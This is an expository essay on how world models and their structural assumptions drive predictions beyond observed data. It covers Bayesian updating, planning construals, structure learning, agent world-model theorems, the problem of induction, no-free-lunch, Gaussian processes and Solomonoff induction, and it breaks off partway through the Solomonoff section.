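# How assumptions about the structure of the world decide predictions where nothing has been observed

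## How a limited reasoner builds a simplified model from evidence

A world model is an internal representation that a person, group or machine uses to predict what will happen. Before acting, the reasoner can run the model forward to find out what the action would probably lead to. Psychology, statistics, economics and artificial intelligence all have theories of how such models form and how observations correct them. Many decisions, though, concern conditions that nobody has observed yet, such as a load heavier than a bridge has ever carried or the first use of a technology. A model still yields predictions for those conditions, but without observations of them, the predictions come from the model's assumptions about the structure of the world.

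Anyone who makes predictions has limited time, memory, computation and data, and a reasoner under these limits is called a bounded reasoner. The idea comes mainly from the economist Herbert Simon. In 1955 he proposed that economic theory stop assuming a decision-maker with unlimited knowledge and computing power, and instead assume one with only as much of each as a real organism could have.

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in 1943 that the nervous system models outside processes, which lets a person try things out in the model first. He thought models were useful because they are cheaper, faster and more convenient than the real thing. Shipbuilders designed the liner Queen Mary with the help of a model in a tank because this was cheaper than testing full-size ships at sea. A person thinking about a bridge can likewise try out different designs without building each one and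 sending a train over it. On Craik's account, the modeler translates the physical object into a working model, obtains a prediction from it, and translates the prediction back into terms of the original object. A bad translation does harm only when somebody acts on the result.

### Fitting a number: the bridge

Take a bridge that has carried loads of up to 10 tonnes and has sagged by about 1 mm for each tonne. An engineer's simplest model of it is one line of arithmetic:

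sag = k × load, with k close to 1 mm per tonne.

This is a low-fidelity model, a world model that leaves out or merges most of the detail of what it represents. The engineer has merged many details into k, including the real bridge's girders, bolts and rust, the wind blowing across it, and whether a lorry stands at the middle of the span or near one end.

Leaving so much out can be the best use of limited resources. Every extra detail takes time to measure and compute with, and every extra number in the model has to be estimated from data. Four readings are enough to estimate one number reasonably well, but not forty. For ordinary loads, a forty-number model might also give nearly the same answer, in which case building it would have little benefit.

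In the one-line model, k is a parameter, a number the engineer can adjust once the model's structure is fixed. The claim that sag depends on load alone, and stays proportional to it, is a structural assumption. Structural assumptions specify which things exist in the model, how they are connected and what form the connections take.

Evidence reaches the parameter through Bayes' rule. Suppose the engineer does not yet know whether k is 1 or 2 and gives each value a probability of one half. That is her prior, the probability she holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. Her posterior is the probability she holds afterwards. For a model M and data D, Bayes' rule states

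P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D).

With two rival models, P(D) cancels when she divides one posterior by the other, which leaves a simpler form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one model than under the other.

Her gauge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so the probability density of a reading that misses the true sag by e millimeters is proportional to exp(−e²/8). She puts 4 tonnes on the bridge and the gauge shows 5 mm. If k is 1, the sag should be 4 mm and the reading is off by 1 mm, which gives exp(−1/8), or 0.88. If k is 2, the sag should be 8 mm and the reading is off by 3 mm, which gives exp(−9/8), or 0.32. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 2.7. Four readings give the following results.

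| Load | Sag if k = 1 | Sag if k = 2 | Gauge reading | Likelihood ratio for k = 1 | Probability that k = 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | 2 mm | 4 mm | 3 mm | 1 | 50% |
| 4 tonnes | 4 mm | 8 mm | 5 mm | 2.7 | 73% |
| 6 tonnes | 6 mm | 12 mm | 6 mm | 90 | 99.6% |
| 10 tonnes | 10 mm | 20 mm | 11 mm | about 22,000 | 99.99998% |

The first reading falls halfway between the two predictions, so it doesn't change her odds. The predictions differ more at heavier loads, which makes the later readings far more informative. By the end, the odds are about 5.4 million to one that k is 1. A colleague who initially gave that value a probability of only 10% would now put the odds at about 600,000 to one, so the two would almost completely agree.

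The model predicts that a 20-tonne lorry will make the bridge sag by 20 mm. The engineer's odds of millions to one apply only to k, so she cannot attach them to this prediction. Both candidates in the table assume that sag stays proportional to load, so comparing them cannot test that assumption. Loads of up to 10 tonnes make up her tested domain, the range of conditions from which she has observations. A load of 20 tonnes lies in the untested domain, and predicting its effect is extrapolation. If the steel begins to yield at 15 tonnes, the bridge may fall under the lorry even though every row of the table is correct.

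### Which details people keep

The engineer simplified deliberately, on paper. People also simplify in their heads when they plan, and psychologists have measured which details they keep. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021; published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues asked participants to steer a dot from a starting point to a goal in a series of on-screen mazes. Each maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the center and seven blue obstacles whose positions varied between mazes. Participants could see the whole maze, so any detail missing from their mental picture was one they had not taken in or had not kept.

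The researchers started from a theory of what an ideal planner with limited capacity ought to do. They call the planner's simplified version of a task a construal, and they give each construal c a value:

value of c = U(plan made with c) − number of obstacles in c.

U measures how well the plan works in the real maze, where each step loses one point. An obstacle is therefore worth including when leaving it out would lower U by more than about one point. The model must include an obstacle that sits across the route, because a plan made without it runs into a wall, but it can omit one in a corner that no sensible route visits.

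In the first experiment, 161 people each went through twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle on an eight-point scale. The researchers sorted the 84 obstacles in two ways: by whether their probability of being included in the simplified model was above 50% under the theory, and by whether their average awareness rating was above the middle of the scale. The two sortings agreed well beyond chance, with an effect size of 0.52, which statisticians usually count as large.

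Ratings of one's own past awareness are weak evidence, so Ho and colleagues built several further tests. They designed new mazes in which some obstacles strongly affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. After each maze, participants saw two obstacles and picked the one that had been there. The theory predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were. Participants might still have remembered certain obstacles from looking at the maze or moving through it, rather than from planning. So 88 new people looked at the same patterns for the same lengths of time while doing an unrelated task, and 80 others followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route that an earlier participant had chosen. The theory still explained the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed invisible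 until the participant moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the obstacles the theory predicted they would. The researchers also compared the theory with ten other explanations, including distance from the path. On all nine measures, removing the theory's predictions from a combined statistical model worsened the fit the most or second most of any factor.

This is good evidence that people keep what matters to a plan and drop much of the rest, but it doesn't show how they do it. Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, which for seven obstacles means 128 separate plans. They say plainly that this is not meant to describe how people think. It could hardly do so, because U depends on how the plan performs in the full maze, and a planner would therefore have to consider every detail before knowing exactly which ones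 were safe to ignore. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that finding the best simplification this way takes more computation than including everything.

Chen and colleagues instead propose a planner that builds its simplified model step by step, without searching for the best one. It starts with only the start, the goal and the central cross, and imagines moving one step. It then looks a little way ahead along the imagined path, adds any obstacle it finds there, and takes the next step. It drops obstacles from memory when they have not mattered for a while. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the data from all nine of the original experiments and highlighted three. In the two where participants uncovered obstacles with the mouse, the new model's predictions correlated with behavior at 0.88 and 0.95, against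 0.65 and 0.74 for the older theory. In the memory experiment the gap was small (0.95 against 0.93), because the two models' predictions were so similar that memory data could hardly separate them.

Chen and colleagues also compared how much memory and computation different ways of planning used on 40 randomly generated mazes. Their planner gave the best trade-off for most combinations of penalties on memory and computation, and it represented fewer objects than the older theory prescribes. But when computation was penalized heavily and memory lightly, the planner that included every object did best, so whether a low-fidelity model is the best use of resources depends on which resource is short.

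Both accounts rely on conditions that don't hold for the 20-tonne lorry. In the mazes, an obstacle matters only when the dot comes close to it, and the whole scene stays in view, so a planner who left something out can look again and put it back. The participants also already knew that walls stop the dot, and only had to choose which walls to think about. Weighing the effort of including a detail against its benefit in the same way, the engineer made a sound choice when she left rusty bolts out of her model for loads of up to 10 tonnes. To make that comparison for 20 tonnes, she would have to know what that load does to rusty bolts, and unlike the participants, she has no scene in view to check.

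### Choosing a structure from a list

Evidence can bear on structure as well as on parameters, and the same rule governs both. Suppose the engineer compares a curved relation, sag = load²/10, with the straight line with k equal to 1. Both predict 10 mm at 10 tonnes, but for the three lighter loads the curve predicts 0.4, 1.6 and 3.6 mm, where the gauge showed 3, 5 and 6. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all four readings gives about 16 to 1 in favor of the straight line. The readings can test these two structures against each other because their predictions differ within the tested domain. A third form that matches the straight line up to 10 tonnes and is three times as steep beyond would predict the same four sags as the straight line, so the likelihood ratio between those two is exactly 1.

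In *The discovery of structural form*, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008) turned the comparison of structures into a general procedure. They wanted to explain discoveries such as Linnaeus's that biological species form a hierarchy and Mendeleev's that the chemical elements form a periodic pattern. Standard methods for finding patterns in data cannot make such discoveries, because the analyst chooses the form beforehand. One common method always returns clusters, for example, and another always returns a tree.

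Kemp and Tenenbaum's program considers several forms at once, including trees, chains, rings and grids. Each form has a small grammar, a set of rules that generates every structure of that form. The ring grammar, for instance, gives every node exactly two neighbors. For each candidate the program calculates

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F),

where F is the form, S is a particular structure of that form (which animal sits on which branch, say) and D is the data. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program then keeps the structure and form with the highest posterior probability. From a table of animals and their features it produced a tree. The votes of US Supreme Court justices yielded a chain, running from one end of the court to the other, and judgments of how similar colors look yielded a ring. Friendships among prisoners came out as a set of separate cliques. Nobody had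 told the program which form suited which data.

However, the program was given its list of possible forms in advance. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), the last of whom helped build the program, describe this as its main limitation in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*. The program cannot represent a ring of trees, or several unconnected chains, because no grammar on its list generates them. Bayes' rule cannot fix this, because a structure that is not on the list has a prior probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The limitation matters even for animals. A tree captures their biological kinship fairly well, but people also reason about animals by habitat, size and what eats what, and these similarities link animals on different branches.

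Lake and colleagues replaced the list with a much less specific assumption, that any pattern of links is possible but fewer links are better. In their main tests, an additional link had to make the data about 400 times more probable to be worth adding. (The penalty for each link is 6 on the scale of natural logarithms, and e⁶ is about 403.) Their program was not given the tree form in advance, but with 33 animals and 102 features it found a backbone much like a tree, with branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals, plus some links across the branches that recorded exceptions.

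A preference for few links is a weaker assumption than a list of forms, but it can still lead to the wrong structure. To check their program, Lake and colleagues generated artificial data from structures they had chosen, with 1,000 features for each. The program recovered the ring and the grid exactly in all ten runs, but it never recovered the chain exactly. In every run it merged objects at the ends of the chain into a single cluster. This saved links, so the merged version scored higher than the structure that had generated the data. The error was mild, since the order of the objects survived. The earlier program had made a similar simplification for a similar reason.

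Such a preference is called inductive bias, which means whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction over others that fit its data equally well. In Kemp and Tenenbaum's program, the bias lies mostly in the list of grammars, and in the later program, mostly in the penalty for each link. Both programs also assume that neighbors in a structure tend to share features. Every learner needs some assumption of this kind, and a different assumption can lead to a different conclusion from the same data. The engineer's equivalent of the list of grammars is the set of relations between load and sag that she thought to write down.

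### Whether capable agents must have a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that all agents in one broad class contain a model of the world, even if nobody built one into them. Acting well without a model would avoid the errors a model can contain, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that this was possible. He held that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can come from reacting to it directly with no internal representation. Many successful AI systems have since learned to act without anyone building an explicit world model into them.

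Their setting is an environment with a finite number of states. An agent in state s takes an action a and arrives in state s′ with a fixed probability, P. A world model, for the purposes of the proof, is an approximate table of these transition probabilities. The agent receives goals, and a goal may be a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order: reach the machine, then replace the part, then restart it. The number of sub-goals is the depth of the goal. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. For every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the chance that the best possible agent would have, where δ is its failure rate. Under those conditions anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

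√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method resembles inferring people's beliefs from the bets they choose. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways and observes which it chooses. A competent agent tends to choose the way more likely to succeed, so its choice is evidence about the probabilities. With enough such choices, the researcher can narrow each probability to a small interval. The researcher needs to observe only the agent's behavior, not its internal workings.

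Suppose an agent has a failure rate of 10% and is competent at goals with 51 sub-goals, a depth of 51. For a transition that happens half the time, the formula gives an error of at most 0.105 in the recovered probability. Cutting that bound to a tenth requires about a hundred times the depth, or 5,001. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the same agent at depth 51 has an error bound of 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. It could treat the event as impossible and still meet every condition of the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with imperfect success or limited horizons need not learn rare transitions. Collapses and other accidents are often rare transitions.

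A second theorem exempts agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the behavior of such an agent, even an optimal one. The main proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully, and Richens and colleagues do not know what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. The proof also shows only that the agent's behavior contains information about the transition probabilities, not that the agent consults a model when it plans.

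The theorem doesn't cover untested domains either, since the environment never changes and the proof assumes the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues compare it with an earlier theorem, in which Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. An agent can be skilled at many goals in one unchanging environment without that causal knowledge. If two variables always move together, for example, the agent can exploit the pattern without knowing which one causes the other.

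*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can satisfy the competence assumption at every depth. For any tolerated failure rate, the agent does worse than that rate on some sufficiently long goal. The proof covers agents that choose their actions from the current state and the goal alone. The intuition is that small shortfalls compound. If an agent has 99% of the best possible chance of achieving a sub-goal, it has only about 5% of the best possible chance of achieving it 300 times in a row. Under the 2025 formula, the model becomes more accurate as goals get deeper, but a real agent eventually fails to meet the competence assumption.

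Lu and colleagues therefore require less. They test one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent performs well on these goals, they can certify that its implied probability for the transition is close to the truth, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n when failures are rare. In a comparison at depth 100, their bound was 0.67%, while the 2025 formula gave 5.31%. They claim nothing about transitions that fail the test because of a further theorem. When an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment under which the same behavior would count as competent, so we can't tell from behavior alone whether the agent understands its environment.

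Their experiments include a maze with 625 positions. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the same agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. The way the researchers built their agents helps explain this difference. In a smaller world of 20 states, the agents learned from random walks of limited length. Where the walks had left entries missing, the researchers filled them in with a uniform distribution, which makes every next state equally likely, so the agent's predictions for those entries came entirely from a default the researchers had chosen.

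To decide whether a transition can be certified, Lu and colleagues need its true probability, or a very good estimate, from a source other than the agent. They suggest logged data, targeted measurements or a simulator. The engineer's log stops at 10 tonnes, and a targeted measurement at 20 tonnes would mean driving the lorry onto the bridge. A simulator could produce an estimate without putting anyone at risk, but it would rely on its own structural assumptions about how steel behaves under that load.

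## Why observations alone never settle a prediction about an untested case

The engineer could take a thousand more readings at loads of up to 10 tonnes, and they would still be consistent with any sag at 20 tonnes. To predict the sag at 20 tonnes, she has to add an assumption that connects the tested loads to the untested one. Philosophers have known of this problem since the eighteenth century, and since the 1990s computer scientists have proved versions of it for learning machines.

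### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished facts about the world from truths that we can work out by thought alone, such as that three times five is half of thirty. Denying such a truth leads to a contradiction, but "the contrary of every matter of fact is still possible," Hume wrote. In his example, we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow, so we cannot deduce that it will from all the earlier sunrises.

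Hume thought it was circular to defend predictions about untested cases by pointing out that such predictions have worked well so far. Their past success is one more observation about the past, and it is evidence about tomorrow only if tomorrow will resemble the past, which is what we were trying to show.

Assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones is not enough to produce a prediction, because the assumption leaves open in which respect they resemble each other. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1954 with an invented word, "grue." In the version given in the University of Notre Dame's *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. No emerald needs to change color to be grue. If people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, all thousand are also grue.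 "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald dug up will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

We can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition includes a date. Suppose a community grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", which covers things that are blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. They would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so their definition of "green" would include a date. We therefore can't tell which word to use from the logical form of the two words. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs the right categories as well as the right formal relationships between sentences.

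The relation that becomes three times as steep beyond 10 tonnes fits the engineer's readings from the bridge, just as the grue hypothesis fits the emeralds observed so far.

### Counting the rules that fit

Grue is one odd rival to a sensible hypothesis. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by simple counting that such rivals are extremely common.

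In one example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. Somebody has observed that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and wants to predict what it does to 0.

Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ complete rules, or about 288 quintillion, fit the observations perfectly. Among the rules that turn 0 into 0, the other 15 outputs can still vary freely, so there are 19¹⁵ such rules, or about 15 quintillion. Just as many turn 0 into 9, or into any other possible output. In general, with n inputs, m of them observed, and k possible outputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules give each possible output at any one unobserved input.

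Most people would guess that 0 turns into 0, because the rule f₁(x) = x comes to mind first. Ebtekar and colleagues compare it with

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where the arithmetic wraps around like a clock with 19 positions. The product of the three brackets is zero whenever x is 4, 8 or 11, so f₂ matches all three observations. At x = 0 the product is −352, and adding 19 nineteen times brings it to 9. So f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9.

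A statistician might object that f₂ comes from a family of rules flexible enough to fit almost anything. This arithmetic has 130,321 rules of the form a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀. Nineteen of them pass through the three observed points, each with a different value at 0, so finding one that fits is unsurprising. Only one of the 361 straight lines, a₁x + a₀, fits. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a good fit to a sample carries over to new data from the same source, favors small families for this reason.

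However, f₂ also belongs to a small family, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. There are 361 of these as well, and f₂ is the only one that fits the data. This family looks rigged, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built it from f₂ after seeing the observations. But they point out that the preference for straight lines did not come from the observations either. A learner who starts with the straight lines will do well if f₁ is the true rule and badly if f₂ is, and the reverse holds for a learner who starts with the other family. According to learning theory, a learner should choose a small family, but the theory doesn't specify which one. A general preference for low powers of x doesn't help much, because it works terribly on some rules that are very easy to describe, such as "round down to the nearest ten".

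If a reasoner starts by giving every rule the same probability, each answer at 0 has a probability of 1/19, and updating on the three observations with Bayes' rule does not change that probability.

Testing on held-back data doesn't settle the prediction either. Suppose the reasoner picks a rule at random from those that fit the first three points and tests it against five further observations. The rule has about a one in 2.5 million chance of passing. If she keeps drawing rules until one passes, that rule will fit all eight points, but its outputs at the remaining 11 will be no better than random guesses. Scientists don't draw their hypotheses at random, but they rely on assumptions to choose which ones are worth testing.

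### Why experience with other problems doesn't help

People often justify an assumption by its record. Straight lines have worked on many earlier problems, so it seems reasonable to begin with one here. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it faces the same obstacle.

Even if a learner eventually discovers the complete rule behind every problem it has faced, those rules don't determine the rule behind the next problem. In the example there are 19¹⁹ possible rules, or about two septillion. If each rule has a number, the learner's history is a list of the rule numbers for the first problem, the second, and so on. This list is itself a rule that turns a problem's position into the number of its rule, and the next problem is a position that hasn't been observed yet. The earlier count therefore applies again. Even if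 the rules behind the last thousand problems were all straight lines, each of the two septillion rules comes next in the same number of possible histories that fit those observations.

The engineer would still face this difficulty if she looked up the records of a thousand other bridges. Those records could be very useful, but only if she assumes that her bridge resembles the others in whatever determines how it responds to 20 tonnes.

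Natural selection can produce creatures that predict untested cases better than chance only if some rules were more common than others at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of an infinite population in which each creature is born with one fixed rule. Each day brings a single input, and only the creatures whose output equals the input survive. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. On the fourth day a new input arrives. If all rules were equally common at the start, one survivor in 19 gets it right, which is the rate for pure guessing. If simple rules were more common at the start, more of the creatures survive. Selection here behaves just like Bayes' rule, with the first generation as the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues think that nature did start unevenly, because molecules fall into simple arrangements more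 readily than into complicated ones. Their own remedy is a prior that favors short computer programs.

### Wolpert's theorem and the objection to it

Counting the possible rules gives no reason to consider them all equally probable, and the argument over the best-known theorem in this area has mostly been about whether to assume that they are.

The theorem comes from Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Wolpert defines a learning algorithm as any fixed procedure that turns data into predictions, and he judges algorithms only by their errors on cases outside the data they learned from. He proved that for any two algorithms, there are, loosely speaking, as many possible truths under which the first has the lower expected error as under which the second does. The proof covers measures of error such as the proportion of wrong answers. This and related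 results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time, whether it predicts that tomorrow's oatmeal will be like today's or that it will be the opposite.

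Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. One scientist holds back part of her data, sees which algorithm predicts it best, and uses that one. A second scientist does the same but uses the algorithm that predicted worst. Under Wolpert's theorem, the second scientist does better as often as the first.

Hardly anyone believes that the second scientist has a sensible method, and critics soon traced the problem to the averaging. Giving the eight oatmeal histories equal weight treats each morning as the toss of a fair coin, whatever happened on the mornings before. The mathematician George Boole had noticed the same effect in 1854. If each ball in a bag is as likely to be black as white, independently of the others, then drawing some of the balls tells you nothing about the next one. Equal weighting therefore assumes a world in which nobody can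 learn anything, so all learning algorithms do equally badly there. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call the assumption absurd for any real situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that Wolpert needed to justify it and did not.

Wolpert anticipated some of this in 1996, when he argued that the equal weighting could be replaced, but that as many possible weightings favor one algorithm as favor the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the same assumption one level up, since he is now treating the weightings equally. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert wrote that the equal weighting was only ever a mathematical tool and that he does not recommend believing in it. He also made a point that his critics need to answer, which is that to show which algorithm suits the real world, they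 must say how the world departs from uniform randomness, not just that it does.

The objection succeeds, I think it is fair to conclude, against the claim that all algorithms are equally good.

It does not affect a weaker claim, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves defend and which involves no averaging. The claim is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Each such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias that fits some situations and not others.

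Sterkenburg and Grünwald also explain why learning theory can still provide useful guarantees. Many standard methods take data and a model that the user supplies, and they are guaranteed to do well relative to that model. The engineer can prove that her way of estimating k is good if sag is proportional to load. Sterkenburg emphasizes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that no comparable guarantee exists for the model itself.

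Hume supposed that all inference from experience relies on a single principle, that nature is uniform. Elliott Sober replied that each inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can need different ones. John Norton similarly holds that local facts, rather than universal rules, justify inferences. An engineer, for example, needs an assumption about steel under heavy loads, which is far easier to discuss than the uniformity of nature. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that a local assumption needs support too. If that support comes from another inference, that inference has its own assumptions, and the chain of justification may never end.

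### One observation and three predictions

A small calculation shows how much of a prediction can come from the assumption. It uses a Gaussian process, a common statistical method for estimating curves from data. The user supplies in advance the average value expected at each input, which is zero everywhere in this example, and a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) for how strongly the curve's values at inputs x and x′ vary together.

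Suppose there is a single observation with no measurement error: the curve has the value 10 at x = 1. The method then gives the following prediction for x = 4:

prediction = 10 × k(4, 1) / k(1, 1).

It also gives a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is:

(standard deviation)² = k(4, 4) − k(4, 1)² / k(1, 1).

Three kernels, each scaled so that the standard deviation at x = 1 was 10 before the observation, give different values of the ratio k(4, 1)/k(1, 1). The squared-exponential kernel assumes a smooth curve whose values at distant points are almost uncorrelated. With a length scale of 1, its ratio is exp(−9/2), or 0.011. The second kernel assumes that the curve repeats every 3 units, so its value at 4 equals its value at 1 and the ratio is 1. The third assumes a straight line through the origin, so the value at 4 is four times the value at 1 and the ratio is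 4.

| Assumption about the curve | Prediction at x = 4 | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with influence fading over a length of 1 | 0.11 | 10.0 |
| Repeats every 3 units | 10 | 0 |
| Straight line through the origin | 40 | 0 |

All three models match the observation perfectly and gave it the same probability density beforehand. The likelihood ratio between any two is therefore 1, and the observation provides no reason to prefer one over another.

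The last column is more troubling than the middle one, because it shows that a model's uncertainty may not reveal when its prediction is unreliable. The first model's uncertainty at x = 4 is almost as large as it was before any data arrived, but the second and third models have no uncertainty, and their predictions contradict each other. The first model's uncertainty also depends on its assumptions. The straight line predicts 40, which is about four of the first model's standard deviations away from the first model's prediction, so someone who trusted the first model would practically rule out 40.

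The standard deviations in the last column depend only on the kernel and on where the observation was made, so they would be the same if the reading at x = 1 had been 1,000 instead of 10. Changing the first kernel's length setting from 1 to 3 raises the prediction to 6.1 and lowers the standard deviation to 8.0. Practitioners usually estimate such settings from data, but a single reading fits every length equally well.

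### What people assume when the data run out

People often make predictions beyond their data, usually without writing down a kernel, so psychologists have to infer their assumptions from their answers. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, taught 108 students at Purdue University a relationship between the amount of an unknown substance and the level of arousal it caused, with both shown as bars on a screen. The amounts could range from 0 to 100, but during 200 training trials the students saw only amounts between 30 and 70, and they saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group learned a straight line, another an exponential curve that leveled off, and a third a quadratic curve shaped like a hill with its peak at 50. The students then completed 45 trials without feedback, 15 with new amounts inside the trained range, 15 with amounts below it and 15 with amounts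 above it.

Inside the trained range, the students did very well, with an average error on new amounts of 3.2 units on a response scale of 250, compared with 2.4 at the end of training. Outside it, their answers went far beyond any they had seen and generally in the right direction, but were consistently too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

The hill-shaped curve shows most clearly how the students extrapolated. In training, its correct answers lay between about 177 and 210, but at the ends of the scale the true curve falls almost to zero. Among the students who extrapolated in both directions, the average answers at the two extremes were about 63 and 81. A straight line from the edge of the trained range, with the curve's slope at that point, would reach about 77. DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of how people learn these relationships. In the best one, people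 remember individual examples and extend a straight line from the nearest ones. Two others assumed that people learn a formula. Outside the trained range, one of these reproduced the straight-line and hill-shaped functions too accurately, and the other made errors that did not match the students'. The fourth model, based on memory alone, barely extrapolated.

The response scale may explain part of the error. The true straight line reaches the top of the scale at an amount of 100, and the hill nearly reaches the bottom at both ends, so mistakes there could go mostly in one direction. But the scale can't explain all of the error, because answers for the straight line were also too low at the other end, where there was room to err either way.

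Of the 36 students who learned the hill, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five extrapolated only at the low end, and two did not extrapolate at all and kept giving answers they had learned in training. Nobody could have told these three groups apart inside the trained range. With the same total number of trials, students who had seen 50 different amounts in that range extrapolated much like those who had seen eight, with no reliable difference between them.

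*Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue, reports experiments in which people tended to rely on prior knowledge of the subject when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training curve very well.

Another way to expose people's assumptions is to let one person's answers become the next person's data. Psychologists call this iterated learning, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, biases in learning and reproduction shape its outcome. In the simplest case to analyze, all the learners share one prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and choose a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. As the chain of learners grows, the probability that the last one holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless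 of what the first learner saw.

In 2007, three psychologists arranged 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw 50 pairs of bars, one pair at a time, and learned to predict the height of one bar from the width of the other. The student then answered 50 test questions without feedback, half on widths from the training set and half on new ones. Those answers became the training data for the next student in the chain, who did not know where they came from. The first student's training pairs followed a rising straight line, a falling straight line or a U-shaped curve, or were random, with eight chains for each of the four conditions.

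By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line, usually within a few generations. Three had settled on a falling line and one had not settled. Most of the chains that began with random pairings also produced a rising line, although their original data contained no such pattern.

These results fit a strong prior preference for rising straight lines and a weaker one for falling lines. They don't prove that people follow Bayes' rule, and if learners choose hypotheses in some other way, a chain might not end at their prior. The test questions also covered the same range of widths as the training, so the chains show how people fill in sparse or noisy data within that range. The Purdue experiments are better evidence of what people do outside it.

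## The case for assuming the simplest structure

When several structures fit the same observations, people often choose the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter interprets it as a method of prediction, in which one keeps the simplest theory consistent with the observations so far and uses it to predict the next one. It would lead the engineer to prefer a straight line to the relation that becomes three times as steep beyond 10 tonnes. But the rule doesn't define "simple" or explain why simple structures should be preferred. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise definition, and Hutter and others have since defended his method as the ideal standard for all prediction from experience.

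### Weighing every program that fits

Solomonoff induction treats every hypothesis as a computer program. The reasoner writes her observations as a string of 0s and 1s and considers every program that could run on a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer. She discards the programs whose output contradicts the string and keeps all the others, however odd. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, credits this step to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who wanted to keep every explanation consistent with the data.

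Each remaining program then gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit, so each additional bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, she adds up the weights like votes:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

probability that the next symbol is 1 = M(x1) / M(x),

where x is the string observed so far and x1 is the same string followed by a 1. Adding useless bits to the end of a program does not create a new one.

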